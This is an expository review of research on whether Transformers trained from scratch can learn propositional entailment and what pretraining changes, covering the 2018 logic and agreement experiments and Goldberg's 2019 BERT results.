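# Whether Transformers trained from scratch can learn logical inference, and what pretraining changes

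## What logical inference, training from scratch and pretraining mean

Logical inference means deciding whether a conclusion follows from given premises by virtue of their form alone. If every artist is a beekeeper and Tom is an artist, then Tom is a beekeeper, and the same holds for any other name and pair of nouns. Conventional logic programs make such inferences by applying rules that a programmer wrote. A neural network starts without these rules. Training adjusts its many numerical weights until its outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. The Transformer, a neural network design from 2017, underlies nearly all of today's large language models. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether it can learn logical inference from examples of the task alone or first needs training on a large amount of ordinary text.

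### Entailment

Logicians call the relation at issue entailment. A entails B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. Many of the experiments use propositional logic, where a situation is a choice of true or false for each letter in the formulas. The letters stand for arbitrary statements, and only the connectives have fixed meanings. "p and q" is true when both letters are true, "p or q" when at least one is, and "not p" when p is false.

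*Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (Evans, Saxton and colleagues, 2018) illustrates entailment with two examples: "p and q" entails "q", but "q or r" does not entail "r". A truth table, which lists every possible combination of truth values, is enough to check both.

| p | q | premise: p and q | conclusion: q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
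| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |

The premise is true only in the top row, and the conclusion is also true there, so the entailment holds. The other rows do not matter, because an entailment fails only if the conclusion can be false when the premise is true.

| q | r | premise: q or r | conclusion: r |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false |
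| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false |

The premise is true in three rows here, and in one of them (q true, r false) the conclusion is false. One such row, called a countermodel, is enough to refute the entailment.

The method is simple, but the tables grow fast. Each added letter doubles the number of rows, so two letters need four rows and ten need 1,024. In the hardest test set that Evans and colleagues built, the average pair of formulas would need a table of almost 850,000 rows. Practical solvers therefore check whether any situation makes "A and not B" true. A entails B exactly when none does, in which case "A and not B" is called unsatisfiable. The main attraction of synthetic logic tasks is that the answer is a mathematical fact, so a program can generate as many examples as an experimenter wants and label every one correctly.

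### Everyday judgements of what follows

Language researchers also use the word "entailment" more loosely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares three cases. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", because the inference holds whichever adjectives are used. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" merely suggests that some failed.

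Datasets for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one ordinary sentence follows from another, mix all of these, because their labels record what annotators thought. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy". Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, point out that annotators commonly treat "Alice is holding a dog" as contradicting "Alice is holding a cat", though she could be holding both. Annotators also disagree. According to *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a real split of opinion in about 20% of the examples they inspected. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that such variation is part of language understanding, not a flaw in the data.

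The difference between everyday and formal inference matters when interpreting test scores. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, trained simple models that ignore word order. The best of them reached 77% on a large everyday dataset and less than 59% on a formal logic task. These scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers, but a model that gets three quarters of the everyday items right without using word order plainly doesn't need much logic to do so. A high score on everyday inference is therefore weak evidence about formal inference. This also applies to the 86.7% that BERT, Google's pretrained Transformer, scored on another everyday dataset in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

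Formal inference problems can be written in English. In an example from Schlegel and colleagues, every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker, and John is a doctor but not a baker. It follows that John is a philosopher, and knowing about doctors or bakers does not help.

### How the networks take in a formula

A Transformer processes all parts of a sequence in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and later versions keep its main parts. The network turns each token (a symbol or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original model. It then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the sequence. Without this second vector, the network could not distinguish "p or not q" from "q or not p", which contain the same four tokens.

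The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original encoder. In each layer, every position derives three new vectors from its current one by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by the square root of the key's length, gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

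output at position i = Σⱼ softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

This operation is attention. After it, a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately, and the next layer starts from the updated vectors.

In "not (a or b)", for instance, the position that holds "or" could collect the values of a and b in one layer, and the position that holds "not" could collect the result in the next, so deeper nesting takes more layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes two main variants of the Transformer. In an encoder, such as BERT, each position can draw on all the others. In a decoder, the variant behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, and the model produces text one token at a time. A decoder can therefore write out intermediate steps and read them back as input, which makes it strictly more powerful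 than a decoder that must answer at once.

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a single vector summarizing what it has read. To relate the first and last symbols of a forty-symbol formula, it has to retain information about the first through thirty-nine updates, whereas a Transformer connects the two directly. But a Transformer relies on position signals for the order of the symbols, which the LSTM gets from reading them in sequence.

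A tree-structured network receives more help than either, because it gets the formula together with its parse, the tree that shows which connective applies to what. For "(not a) or b" it computes a vector for "not a" from the vector for a, then combines that with the vector for b, using separate weights for each connective. The parse is easy to supply in logic because it is unambiguous, but supplying it means that a tree-structured network and a Transformer are not doing quite the same task.

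These differences give each design its own inductive bias, that is, a tendency towards some solutions over others when the training data allow several.

### Training from scratch, pretraining and fine-tuning

Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the task's own data. For their logic task, Tran and colleagues generated 60,000 pairs of formulas and trained on 80% of them. Everything the network learns about "and", "or", "not" and brackets comes from those training pairs.

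Pretraining adds a long stage before this, in which the network trains on a large general corpus and the correct answers come from the text itself. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to predict them from the words on both sides. In a smaller task, BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source. The corpus held about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Most current models predict the next word instead. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a specific task. For BERT, that meant adding one output layer and adjusting all the weights on labelled examples, which took at most an hour on a single Google machine-learning processor.

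Comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch does not test a single factor, because several things change together. The pretrained model is trained on orders of magnitude more data, and it starts with a good deal of English grammar and with knowledge of what words mean and how the world usually goes. Some of this knowledge takes more text to learn. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, found that 10 to 100 million words were enough for models to encode most of the grammatical and semantic features they tested, while commonsense knowledge took far more. The models also differ in size. Tran and colleagues tried Transformers of two to four layers, with vectors of at most 512 numbers, while the larger BERT has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million weights.

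Pretraining may also make later training easier. Schlegel and colleagues chose pretrained models for their logic experiments because these tended to reach a solution faster than models trained from scratch, even though predicting words has little to do with checking logical consistency. So a pretrained model could beat a small one on a logic task for any of these reasons, none of which requires a grasp of inference.

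Pretrained models do not always do better than models trained from scratch. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) gave the same simple tasks to small Transformers trained from scratch and to five pretrained language models. The small models learned to tell whether a string has more ones than zeros, at every length tested. The pretrained models, given three worked examples and answering without written reasoning, failed on long strings. The results were reversed when the task was to tell whether a graph contains a given edge. With written reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks.

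### What counts as having learned inference

Researchers say a model "has learned to reason" to mean at least three different things. The weakest is that it fits its training data, and models can fail even at that. Altabaa and colleagues trained small Transformers on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones. With 65,536 training examples of eight-bit strings, the models scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on those same examples, not much better than guessing.

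An in-distribution test is more demanding, because it uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. Passing it rules out plain memorising, but does not show that the model has found the rule. Randomly generated logic problems contain statistical features, which are surface properties that correlate with the right answer without determining it. For example, a given conclusion is more likely to be provable when a problem supplies more rules, so a model can beat guessing by counting rules.

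An out-of-distribution test uses examples drawn differently from the training data. They may be longer than any in training, come from another sampling procedure, or contain combinations that the training set left out. Success on longer examples is called length generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) distinguishes six main types of generalisation in the literature, so a claim that a model "fails out of distribution" should specify which shift was tested. In a task about matching nested brackets, the small Transformers of Altabaa and colleagues succeeded at every length they had trained on but mostly failed on longer strings. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when the training data lacked the pattern "not (… or …)", none of the tested architectures could handle even "not (a or b)".

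Schlegel and colleagues note that tests of this sort have only negative predictive power, meaning that a low score shows that a model lacks an ability, but a high score does not prove that it has it. Out-of-distribution success is better evidence than in-distribution success, but it only covers the shifts that somebody thought to test. Failure also needs careful interpretation, since a model that handles short proofs from any source but does poorly on long ones has learned something, even if it is not the general rule.

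### What a network can represent and what training finds

A network may fail a logic task because no setting of its weights solves it, or because training doesn't find a setting that does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) show an example of the second case in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each of their problems gives facts, rules of the form "if A and B then C", and a query, and the model must say whether the query can be proved. The reasoning depth is the number of successive rule applications needed. They set BERT's weights by hand so that the first layer parses the input and each later layer applies the rules once. In general, n layers are enough for depth n − 2, and the hand-set BERT solved every problem up to depth ten. A BERT with the same architecture that learned from examples was almost perfect on problems sampled the same way as its training data, but failed when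 the sampling changed.

Altabaa and colleagues found a milder version of the same thing in their graph task. Small Transformers could not learn the task from the final answer alone, but Transformers of the same design could once training also gave them the right answer for every edge.

The gap between what a Transformer can compute and what it can learn persists when models write out their steps. With enough steps, a Transformer can in theory carry out any computation. But *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) proves that, with standard position signals and a fixed alphabet, the problems it can learn in a way that extends to longer inputs all lie in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. So a theoretical construction does not show that training will find the solution, and a failed training run may reflect a limit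 of training rather than of the architecture.

### The dispute

That second point keeps the argument about Transformers and logic open. In 2018 Tran and colleagues and Evans and colleagues separately reported that Transformers trained from scratch did worse than recurrent networks on synthetic logic tasks, and Tran and colleagues took recurrence to be important wherever hierarchical structure matters. A year later, Goldberg's *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019) found that pretrained BERT did very well on the kind of grammar test where Transformers trained from scratch had trailed, though BERT was trained on a larger corpus and could use the words on both sides of the missing word. One reading is that the small datasets were at fault, not the architecture, and that a Transformer trained on enough text acquires the structure it had seemed unable to capture. The other is that learning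 grammar is different from learning inference. A model can correctly pair "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" and still be unable to work out whether one formula entails another, in which case pretraining has supplied syntax but the question of whether Transformers can learn logical inference is as open as it was in 2018.

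## 2018: Transformers trained from scratch do worse than recurrent networks on logic

Tran and colleagues took their logic test from a small language that Stanford researchers invented before the Transformer existed. In *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014) asked whether a network that turns a sentence into one vector can keep enough of the sentence's meaning for logical deduction. In *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015) used the same language to compare tree-structured networks with an LSTM.

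### Six letters, three connectives and seven relations

The language has six letters and the connectives "and", "or" and "not". Formulas can nest to any depth, and only the brackets show what each connective applies to. Given two formulas, a network has to pick which of seven labels describes how they relate.

The labels come from a logic for natural language by Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning. Each formula is true in some set of situations, and the label records how the first formula's set relates to the second's.

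| Relation | How the two sets relate | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | the first lies inside the second | a | a or b |
| reverse entailment | the second lies inside the first | a or b | a |
| equivalence | they are the same | a or b | not (not a and not b) |
| negation | they don't overlap, and together they cover every situation | a | not a |
| alternation | they don't overlap, and some situations lie in neither | a and b | not a |
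| cover | they overlap, and together they cover every situation | a or b | not a |
| independence | none of the above | a | b |

A program can compute each pair's label from the two formulas' truth tables. Bowman and colleagues discarded formulas that are always true or always false, because the seven relations are not defined for them. They also limited each pair to at most four of the six letters. Without that limit, most pairs would have had few letters in common, and "independence" would nearly always have been the right answer. Even with the limit, the most frequent label covered just over half of the pairs, so a score of 50% is no better than always guessing that label.

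The language makes it easy to test whether a network generalises to longer formulas. Bowman and colleagues sorted the pairs by the number of connectives in the longer formula, up to twelve, then trained only on the shorter pairs and tested on all lengths. If accuracy drops sharply just above the training limit, the network has probably learned particular formula shapes. A gradual decline suggests that it has learned something closer to the general rule.

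In 2015 the tree-structured networks' accuracy fell gradually as formulas grew longer, and the LSTM's did so only with enough training data. With 90,000 training pairs of up to four connectives, the LSTM's accuracy fell by 10% between formulas with four connectives and formulas with five, compared with 4.4% for the next worst model. With 160,000 pairs of up to six connectives, its drop just above six was only 3%. The LSTM still trailed the tree-structured networks throughout. So three years before anyone compared it with a Transformer on this language, the recurrent network was the one that lacked the right built-in structure and needed more data to compensate. Bowman and colleagues left attention out of their comparison because they saw no reason for it to help or harm a network's ability to capture structure.

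### How Evans and colleagues removed the easy cues

Evans and colleagues at DeepMind built a new dataset instead. The task is simpler, because a network only has to decide whether A entails B, but the formulas draw on 26 letters and also use "if … then". The researchers were mainly concerned that a network might get the answers right without doing any logic.

The obvious way to make such a dataset is to draw random formulas and keep some pairs where A entails B as positive examples and some where it doesn't as negative ones. Evans and colleagues generated 50,000 pairs this way to check the method. "And" was the outermost connective of the premise in 35% of the positive pairs and 20% of the negative ones, and "or" was the outermost connective of the conclusion in 34% and 16%. This happens because "X and Y" is true under few assignments of truth values, so the conclusion is more likely to be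 true under all of them, while "X or Y" is true under many, so it is easier to entail. On average, the premises of positive pairs were true under 3.7 assignments and those of negative pairs under 10.3. A network could therefore do well above chance using only the outermost connective.

To solve this, they sampled four formulas at a time, A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂, such that A₁ entails B₁ and A₂ entails B₂, but A₁ does not entail B₂ and A₂ does not entail B₁.

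| Premise | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| p | p or q | yes |
| not p and not q | not q | yes |
| p | not q | no |
| not p and not q | p or q | no |

Every formula appears in exactly one positive pair and one negative pair. Any property of a single formula, such as its length, its outermost connective or the number of situations that make it true, is therefore equally common among the positives and the negatives. A network has to compare the two formulas to beat chance.

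The one remaining cue is that conclusions in negative pairs contain more letters that are missing from the premise, 1.60 on average against 1.25 in positive pairs. The difference is smaller than under random sampling (1.39 against 0.80), but a network can still exploit it without understanding any connective. To measure how well a network can do using such cues, Evans and colleagues trained baselines that average the vectors of all the symbols, ignoring their order.

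The training set held 100,000 pairs, with one to ten connectives requested per formula. The "easy" test was in-distribution, with new pairs drawn in the same way. The "hard" test used formulas with 15 to 20 connectives, longer than any in training. Evans and colleagues also removed test formulas that differed from a training formula only in the choice of letters. The main results below are percentages of correct answers. Half of the pairs are entailments, so guessing scores 50%.

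| Model | Receives the parse? | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores order) | no | 57.1 | 51.0 |
| Transformer | no | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| LSTM, both formulas in one sequence | no | 61.8 | 56.2 |
| LSTM encoder, each formula separately | no | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| TreeLSTM (tree-structured) | yes | 77.8 | 74.2 |
| PossibleWorldNet (tree-structured) | yes | 98.6 | 96.7 |

The Transformer did no better than the model that ignores order, even on the easy test. That test doesn't require generalisation to longer formulas or to anything else unusual, so the Transformer had not learned the task. Evans and colleagues concluded that the architecture captures enough structure for translation but not the more hierarchical structure of logical expressions. However, a failed training run would produce the same score, and their table doesn't include training accuracy, which would help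 show whether the network had memorised its examples or never fitted them.

The LSTM's lead over the Transformer also depends on which LSTM is compared. The better one processed each formula separately and led by 11.5 points on the easy test. The LSTM that received both formulas together, as the Transformer did, led by only 5 points and was also close to the order-blind baseline.

Tang, Smolensky and de Sa (2018), in *A Simple Recurrent Unit with Reduced Tensor Product Representations*, trained their own LSTM on the same dataset. It reached 88.6% on the validation pairs, compared with 68.3% for the best LSTM of Evans and colleagues. Its vectors were no longer than the longest that Evans and colleagues had tried (64 numbers). Among other changes, it took the largest value of each vector component over all positions, instead of keeping only the final state, and it gave the classifier the two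 formula vectors along with their difference and product. If choices like these can change one architecture's accuracy by 20 points, an 11-point gap between two architectures, each tried in one narrow range of settings, doesn't show which is better.

### How PossibleWorldNet works

The last row of the table is for Evans and colleagues' own network, which shows how much the right built-in structure can help. The network is built to follow the definition of entailment by checking A and B in many situations.

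PossibleWorldNet first draws a set of random vectors, at most 256 of them, which serve as the "worlds". For each world, every letter gets its own vector, which the network computes by multiplying the world's vector by a matrix that it has learned for that letter. The network then combines these vectors up the parse, as other tree-structured networks do, and rescales each result to length one. This yields one vector for A and one for B in each world, and a final small layer turns the two into a number between 0 and 1. The number is a soft version of the statement "if A is true here, so is B". The prediction is the product of these numbers over all worlds:

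P(A entails B) = ∏ᵢ σ(W · [vᵢ(A), vᵢ(B)] + b)

Here vᵢ(A) is the vector for A in world i, W and b are learned weights, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because the values for the worlds are multiplied, a single value near zero brings the product close to zero, just as a single countermodel refutes an entailment.

The network has to learn what "and" and "not" mean from the yes-or-no labels alone. But it receives the parse, and its designers built in the procedure of checking many situations and rejecting the entailment if it fails in any of them.

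Evans and colleagues compared PossibleWorldNet with a crude method that samples rows of the real truth table and looks for a countermodel among them. They estimated that on the hard test this method would be right 75.9% of the time with 32 random rows and 97.2% with 256. PossibleWorldNet, with at most 256 worlds, scored 96.7%. The similarity of the last two figures suggests that it learned to treat its random vectors as assignments of true and false. Its accuracy also rose steadily with the number of worlds, although extra worlds add no weights to the network. On the test set with the largest truth tables, where 256 rows are about 0.03% of the average table, its accuracy fell to 73.4%, compared with 59.3% for the TreeLSTM and 50.3% for the Transformer.

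This is good evidence that networks trained from scratch can learn what the connectives do. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose architectures, because this network's design included the structure of the solution, which is the hardest part of the problem.

### Training on short formulas and testing on longer ones

Tran and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether a network needs recurrence to learn nested structure that it isn't given explicitly. They compared an LSTM with a Transformer on their 60,000 pairs, which were written in Bowman's language and had one to twelve connectives.

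Both networks had to summarise each formula separately in a fixed-size vector before a small classifier chose one of the seven relations. The LSTM's last state already provides this vector, but a Transformer produces one vector per token, so Tran and colleagues added a layer to combine them. Two learned queries each took a weighted average of the token vectors, and the two averages together represented the formula.

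When Tran and colleagues trained on pairs of formulas of all lengths, the two architectures performed similarly. When they trained only on pairs with at most six connectives, the LSTM did better both on pairs of that size and on longer ones, with seven to twelve connectives. They published these results as curves without exact figures, and summed up both their experiments by saying that LSTMs "slightly but consistently" outperformed Transformers.

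In the first of these results, a small Transformer trained from scratch did about as well as the LSTM on a seven-way logic task when given examples of every length. This seems to conflict with the idea that the architecture can't represent nested formulas, and with the near-chance score that Evans and colleagues reported for a Transformer on an apparently simpler yes-or-no question.

The second result has two possible causes, because cutting the training set at six connectives removes the long examples and also leaves fewer examples overall. Even before the cut, the set had only 48,000 pairs, whereas Bowman and colleagues used 160,000 with the same cut-off when their LSTM generalised well. The Transformer also failed to match the LSTM on short formulas. Difficulty extrapolating to longer formulas wouldn't explain that, which suggests that a shortage of data was at least part of the problem.

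Recurrent networks don't extrapolate reliably either. In *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, Mul and Zuidema (2019) trained several on pairs of sentences such as "all Germans love all Romans", using a theorem prover to assign the same seven labels. After training on just under 30,000 pairs, an LSTM labeled 94.6% of new pairs correctly, and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) 96.0%. Both did at least as well as a tree-structured network that was given the parse, which reached 94.1%. When Mul and Zuidema trained on sentences of five, seven and eight words and tested on six and nine, the GRU reached 90.4% and the LSTM 88.8%. But when they trained on five to seven words and tested on eight and nine, every network scored poorly. They did not test a Transformer, and their sentences follow a fixed frame with little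 nesting, so their results don't bear directly on the 2018 comparison. The results do suggest that success on longer inputs depends heavily on which lengths the training set includes.

### The agreement experiment

The other experiment by Tran and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in English. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. To get the verb right despite attractors, a network has to track which noun is the subject, so researchers use the test as a stand-in for a grasp of sentence structure.

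Tran and colleagues took their sentences from a dataset that Tal Linzen and two colleagues published in 2016. They trained on a tenth of it and tested on almost all the rest. They also trained each architecture in two ways. In one, the network learned to predict the next word, and passed a test item if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, such as "are" over "is" for a plural subject. In the other, it learned to answer "singular" or "plural".

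Both architectures scored high, but the LSTM did better under both kinds of training, and its lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors. The two were close at predicting the next word in general, with perplexities (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better) of 67.06 for the LSTM and 69.14 for the Transformer. Tran and colleagues found that some parts of the Transformer's attention mechanism in the upper layers often put the most weight on the subject, but less often as the distance between subject and verb grew. They attributed the LSTM's lead to compressing the whole history into one vector, which they argued forces a network to learn the structure of its input, whereas direct access to every earlier word does not. This is plausible, but they ran no experiment to test it.

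A second set of scores on the same data complicates their finding. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) trained a standard Transformer to predict the next word and compared it with the best published LSTM results.

| Number of attractors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best LSTM | 99.3 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 84.2 | 99.1 |
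| Transformer | 97.3 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 88.3 | 96.2 |

The Transformer was behind the LSTM overall, as Tran and colleagues had found. But the gap shrank as attractors were added, and with five of them the Transformer was four points ahead. Tran and colleagues' curves, which went up to four attractors, showed the opposite pattern. Sentences with five attractors are rare, so the four-point lead may be noisy, and the LSTM scores come from a different research group with its own settings. Still, a network that couldn't track structure should have trailed most on sentences with many attractors, and the Transformer trailed most on those with the fewest. Dehghani and colleagues then closed the overall gap with a Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, which reached 99.2%.

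In the most direct reply, *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) trained both architectures to translate English into German. They checked whether each model gave the correct translation a higher probability than the same sentence with the number of the verb changed. They first used 5.9 million sentence pairs, then about 135,000, chosen to be similar to the amount Tran and colleagues had used. Finally, they also copied Tran and colleagues' main settings, including the number of attention heads. A head is one of several copies of the attention operation that run side by side in a layer, each with its own weights. The figures below are accuracies on sentences where more than ten words separate subject and verb.

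| Training data and settings | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 million pairs, eight heads | 95.1 | 97.1 |
| 135,000 pairs, same settings | 77.3 | 74.6 |
| 135,000 pairs, Tran's settings, two heads | 77.7 | 71.9 |
| 135,000 pairs, Tran's settings, eight heads | 77.7 | 75.3 |

Tang and colleagues considered the two architectures similar in the second row and attributed the Transformer's lower scores to its settings, above all the small number of heads. Their results partly support this, since going from two heads to eight recovered 3.4 of the 5.8 points by which the Transformer trailed. But in the second row it trailed by 2.7 points even with the settings that had put it ahead on the large dataset. I would give the amount of data at least as much weight as the number of heads.

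 Even so, the study used a different task and a different test set, and as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, it is not a replication.

A similar reversal had already happened with LSTMs. Earlier work with this agreement test had concluded that LSTMs fail to learn such long-range dependencies. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, found that they succeed if they have enough capacity, so the earlier failure was due to the small size of the model tested.

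### How far the 2018 results go

The Transformers in both studies were small. Evans and colleagues tried six to ten layers but kept the vectors to 32 or 64 numbers. Tran and colleagues used longer vectors but at most four layers and four heads. Each team searched a grid of settings and kept the best model, which is a fair comparison only if the grid includes good settings for both architectures. Researchers knew much less about how to train Transformers, which had been in use for about a year, than LSTMs, which had been in use for two decades.

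Neither logic dataset was large, though Evans et al. and Tran et al. could both have generated as many pairs as they liked. Neither study reports how the gap between the architectures changes as the training set grows. Bowman et al. had reported this for the LSTM and the tree-structured networks, in the most informative part of their experiment.

The fixed-size vector that summarizes each formula in the logic task of Tran and colleagues is a further handicap, and it may hurt the Transformer more than the LSTM. It prevents the Transformer from using attention to relate parts of one formula directly to parts of the other. The vector is large enough in principle. For a given choice of four letters, a formula can be true or false under each of 16 assignments, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible meanings, which a few hundred numbers can easily distinguish. But learning to pack a formula into such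 a summary is an extra task for the Transformer, while the LSTM is designed to produce one. The vector can't be the whole explanation, because the Transformer of Evans and colleagues received both formulas together and did worse still.

Together the two studies support only the claim that, with small models and tens of thousands of training examples, recurrent networks learned propositional logic somewhat better than Transformers did, and networks that received the parse learned it much better than either. Tran and colleagues made a broader claim for recurrence, although they added that Transformers match or beat LSTMs in translation. Their data can't support the broader claim, because they never varied training set size independently of formula length, and their Transformer matched the recurrent network once it had seen long formulas in training.

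Later studies followed up on the agreement and logic halves of their paper separately. In 2019, Goldberg tested BERT on agreement but not logic, while the researchers who retested logic used different models and still trained them from scratch.

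## 2019: Pretrained BERT does well on grammar, and what follows for logic

Goldberg ran agreement tests on the pretrained BERT models that Google had released, and they beat the published LSTM scores on most of the tests. He had expected BERT to do badly on grammar because it relies on attention instead of reading words in order, and Tran and colleagues' agreement results had supported that expectation.

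### Goldberg's experiment

BERT is pretrained mainly to predict hidden words, so Goldberg could test it the same way, without fine-tuning. He gave it a complete sentence with only the verb hidden, such as "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", and compared its scores for "is" and "are". BERT passed if the correct form scored higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. He tested BERT Base, which has 12 layers, and the larger BERT Large.

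One set of sentences came from the Wikipedia data that Tran and colleagues had used. BERT Base got 97%, 97%, 96% and 97% right on sentences with one, two, three and four attractors, and BERT Large was within a point of those scores. The best LSTM scores that Dehghani and colleagues had listed fell from 97.2% to 90.0% over the same range, though on a different selection of sentences. BERT's steady accuracy is still notable, because a model that relied partly on nearby nouns should do worse with more attractors.

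But BERT had trained on Wikipedia and might have remembered some of the sentences or guessed the verb from their meaning. To rule this out, Goldberg used nonsense sentences that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had made by replacing each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. BERT Base scored 83% and BERT Large 80%, against about 74% for an LSTM. The set is small, with 383 pairs, and 311 of them contain no attractor.

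The most detailed results come from sentences that Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen wrote to test one grammatical pattern at a time. The figures show the percentage of correct answers, and the LSTM and human scores are Marvin and Linzen's.

| Pattern | Example | BERT Base | LSTM | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | the author laughs | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| Inside a reported statement | the mechanics said the author has books | 83 | 99 | 93 |
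| Short coordination | the authors laugh and have books | 89 | 90 | 82 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | the author next to the guards has books | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause | the author that likes the guards has books | 84 | 56 | 88 |
| Across an object relative clause | the movie that the guards like has drama | 89 | 50 | 85 |

The LSTM performed at chance when an object relative clause separated the subject and verb, while BERT was slightly more accurate than people. The LSTM clearly beat BERT only on reported statements, by 16 points. Goldberg suspected that the LSTM had overfitted to that construction.

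He noted limits to the comparison. BERT uses the words on both sides of the verb, while the LSTMs used only the words before it. BERT was also trained on a different and much larger corpus than the LSTM in the nonsense test, which was trained on roughly 80 million words. He left "is" and "are" out of the Wikipedia and nonsense sets because the noun after them often reveals whether the verb should be singular or plural, though BERT's scores were generally a little higher with them included. He also left out verbs that BERT's vocabulary splits into pieces. BERT Base beat BERT Large on many of the patterns, so size alone does not explain the results.

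### From BERT's scores to a claim about logic

Goldberg concluded only that models built purely on attention can probably capture the same regularities of grammar as LSTMs, and probably do so better. His result also invites a longer argument:

1. Transformers trained from scratch trail recurrent networks on tests of structure.
2. Pretrained Transformers do not.
3. So a large text corpus supplies the regularities that the small datasets lacked.
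4. So the poor results on logic in 2018 had the same cause, and pretraining would cure them too.

Each step is weaker than it looks.

Whether Transformers trail recurrent networks without pretraining depends on how much data they get. Goldberg cited Tang and colleagues, whose Transformer kept up with recurrent networks at agreement when it had plenty of translation data. When they later reran the comparison with the same surrounding components for both designs, the Transformer scored 96.6% and the recurrent network 96.9%. BERT Base differs from the Transformers that Tran and colleagues tested in its corpus and also in its number of attention heads, the setting that Tang and colleagues blamed. It has 12 heads in each layer, three times the most that Tran and colleagues tried.

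Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, trained an LSTM and GPT-2, a Transformer from OpenAI, from random weights on the same newspaper text. This is small-scale pretraining, because the models learned to predict words and not to pass grammar tests. With 1 million tokens, GPT-2 was far worse than the LSTM at predicting text (a perplexity of 530 against 98), but with 42 million it was far better (32 against 57). Across 34 sets of grammar tests, the GPT-2 models trained on 14 and 42 million tokens scored about as well as the released GPT-2, which was trained on more than a hundred times as much text.

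This is imperfect evidence that a Transformer needs only a modest corpus, because some information from a larger corpus leaked in. GPT-2 reads fragments of words, and Hu and colleagues took the list of fragments from the released model, which was trained on more text. When they trained GPT-2 on whole words instead, its grammar scores dropped sharply. They also concluded that, over the range they tested, the choice of architecture affected grammar scores more than the amount of text did, which counts against attributing the scores to the corpus alone.

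The claim that pretrained Transformers no longer trail LSTMs on grammar depends on the test. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) compared their own LSTMs with published scores for BERT and for GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, when the two Transformers saw only the words before the verb. In seven of ten agreement patterns, BERT and GPT did no better than the LSTMs, which had trained on at most 80 million words. The researchers suggest that seeing the rest of the sentence makes the task much easier. For example, in "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", the word "bad" shows that the relative clause is over and the gap needs the main verb.

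The comparison is rough because the two groups scored the models differently and used different verbs. It also puts BERT at a disadvantage, since BERT always saw the words on both sides during pretraining. But GPT reads only from left to right, so the test suits it, and it had trained on a billion words. At least part of BERT's lead over the LSTMs therefore came from being tested on an easier version of the task.

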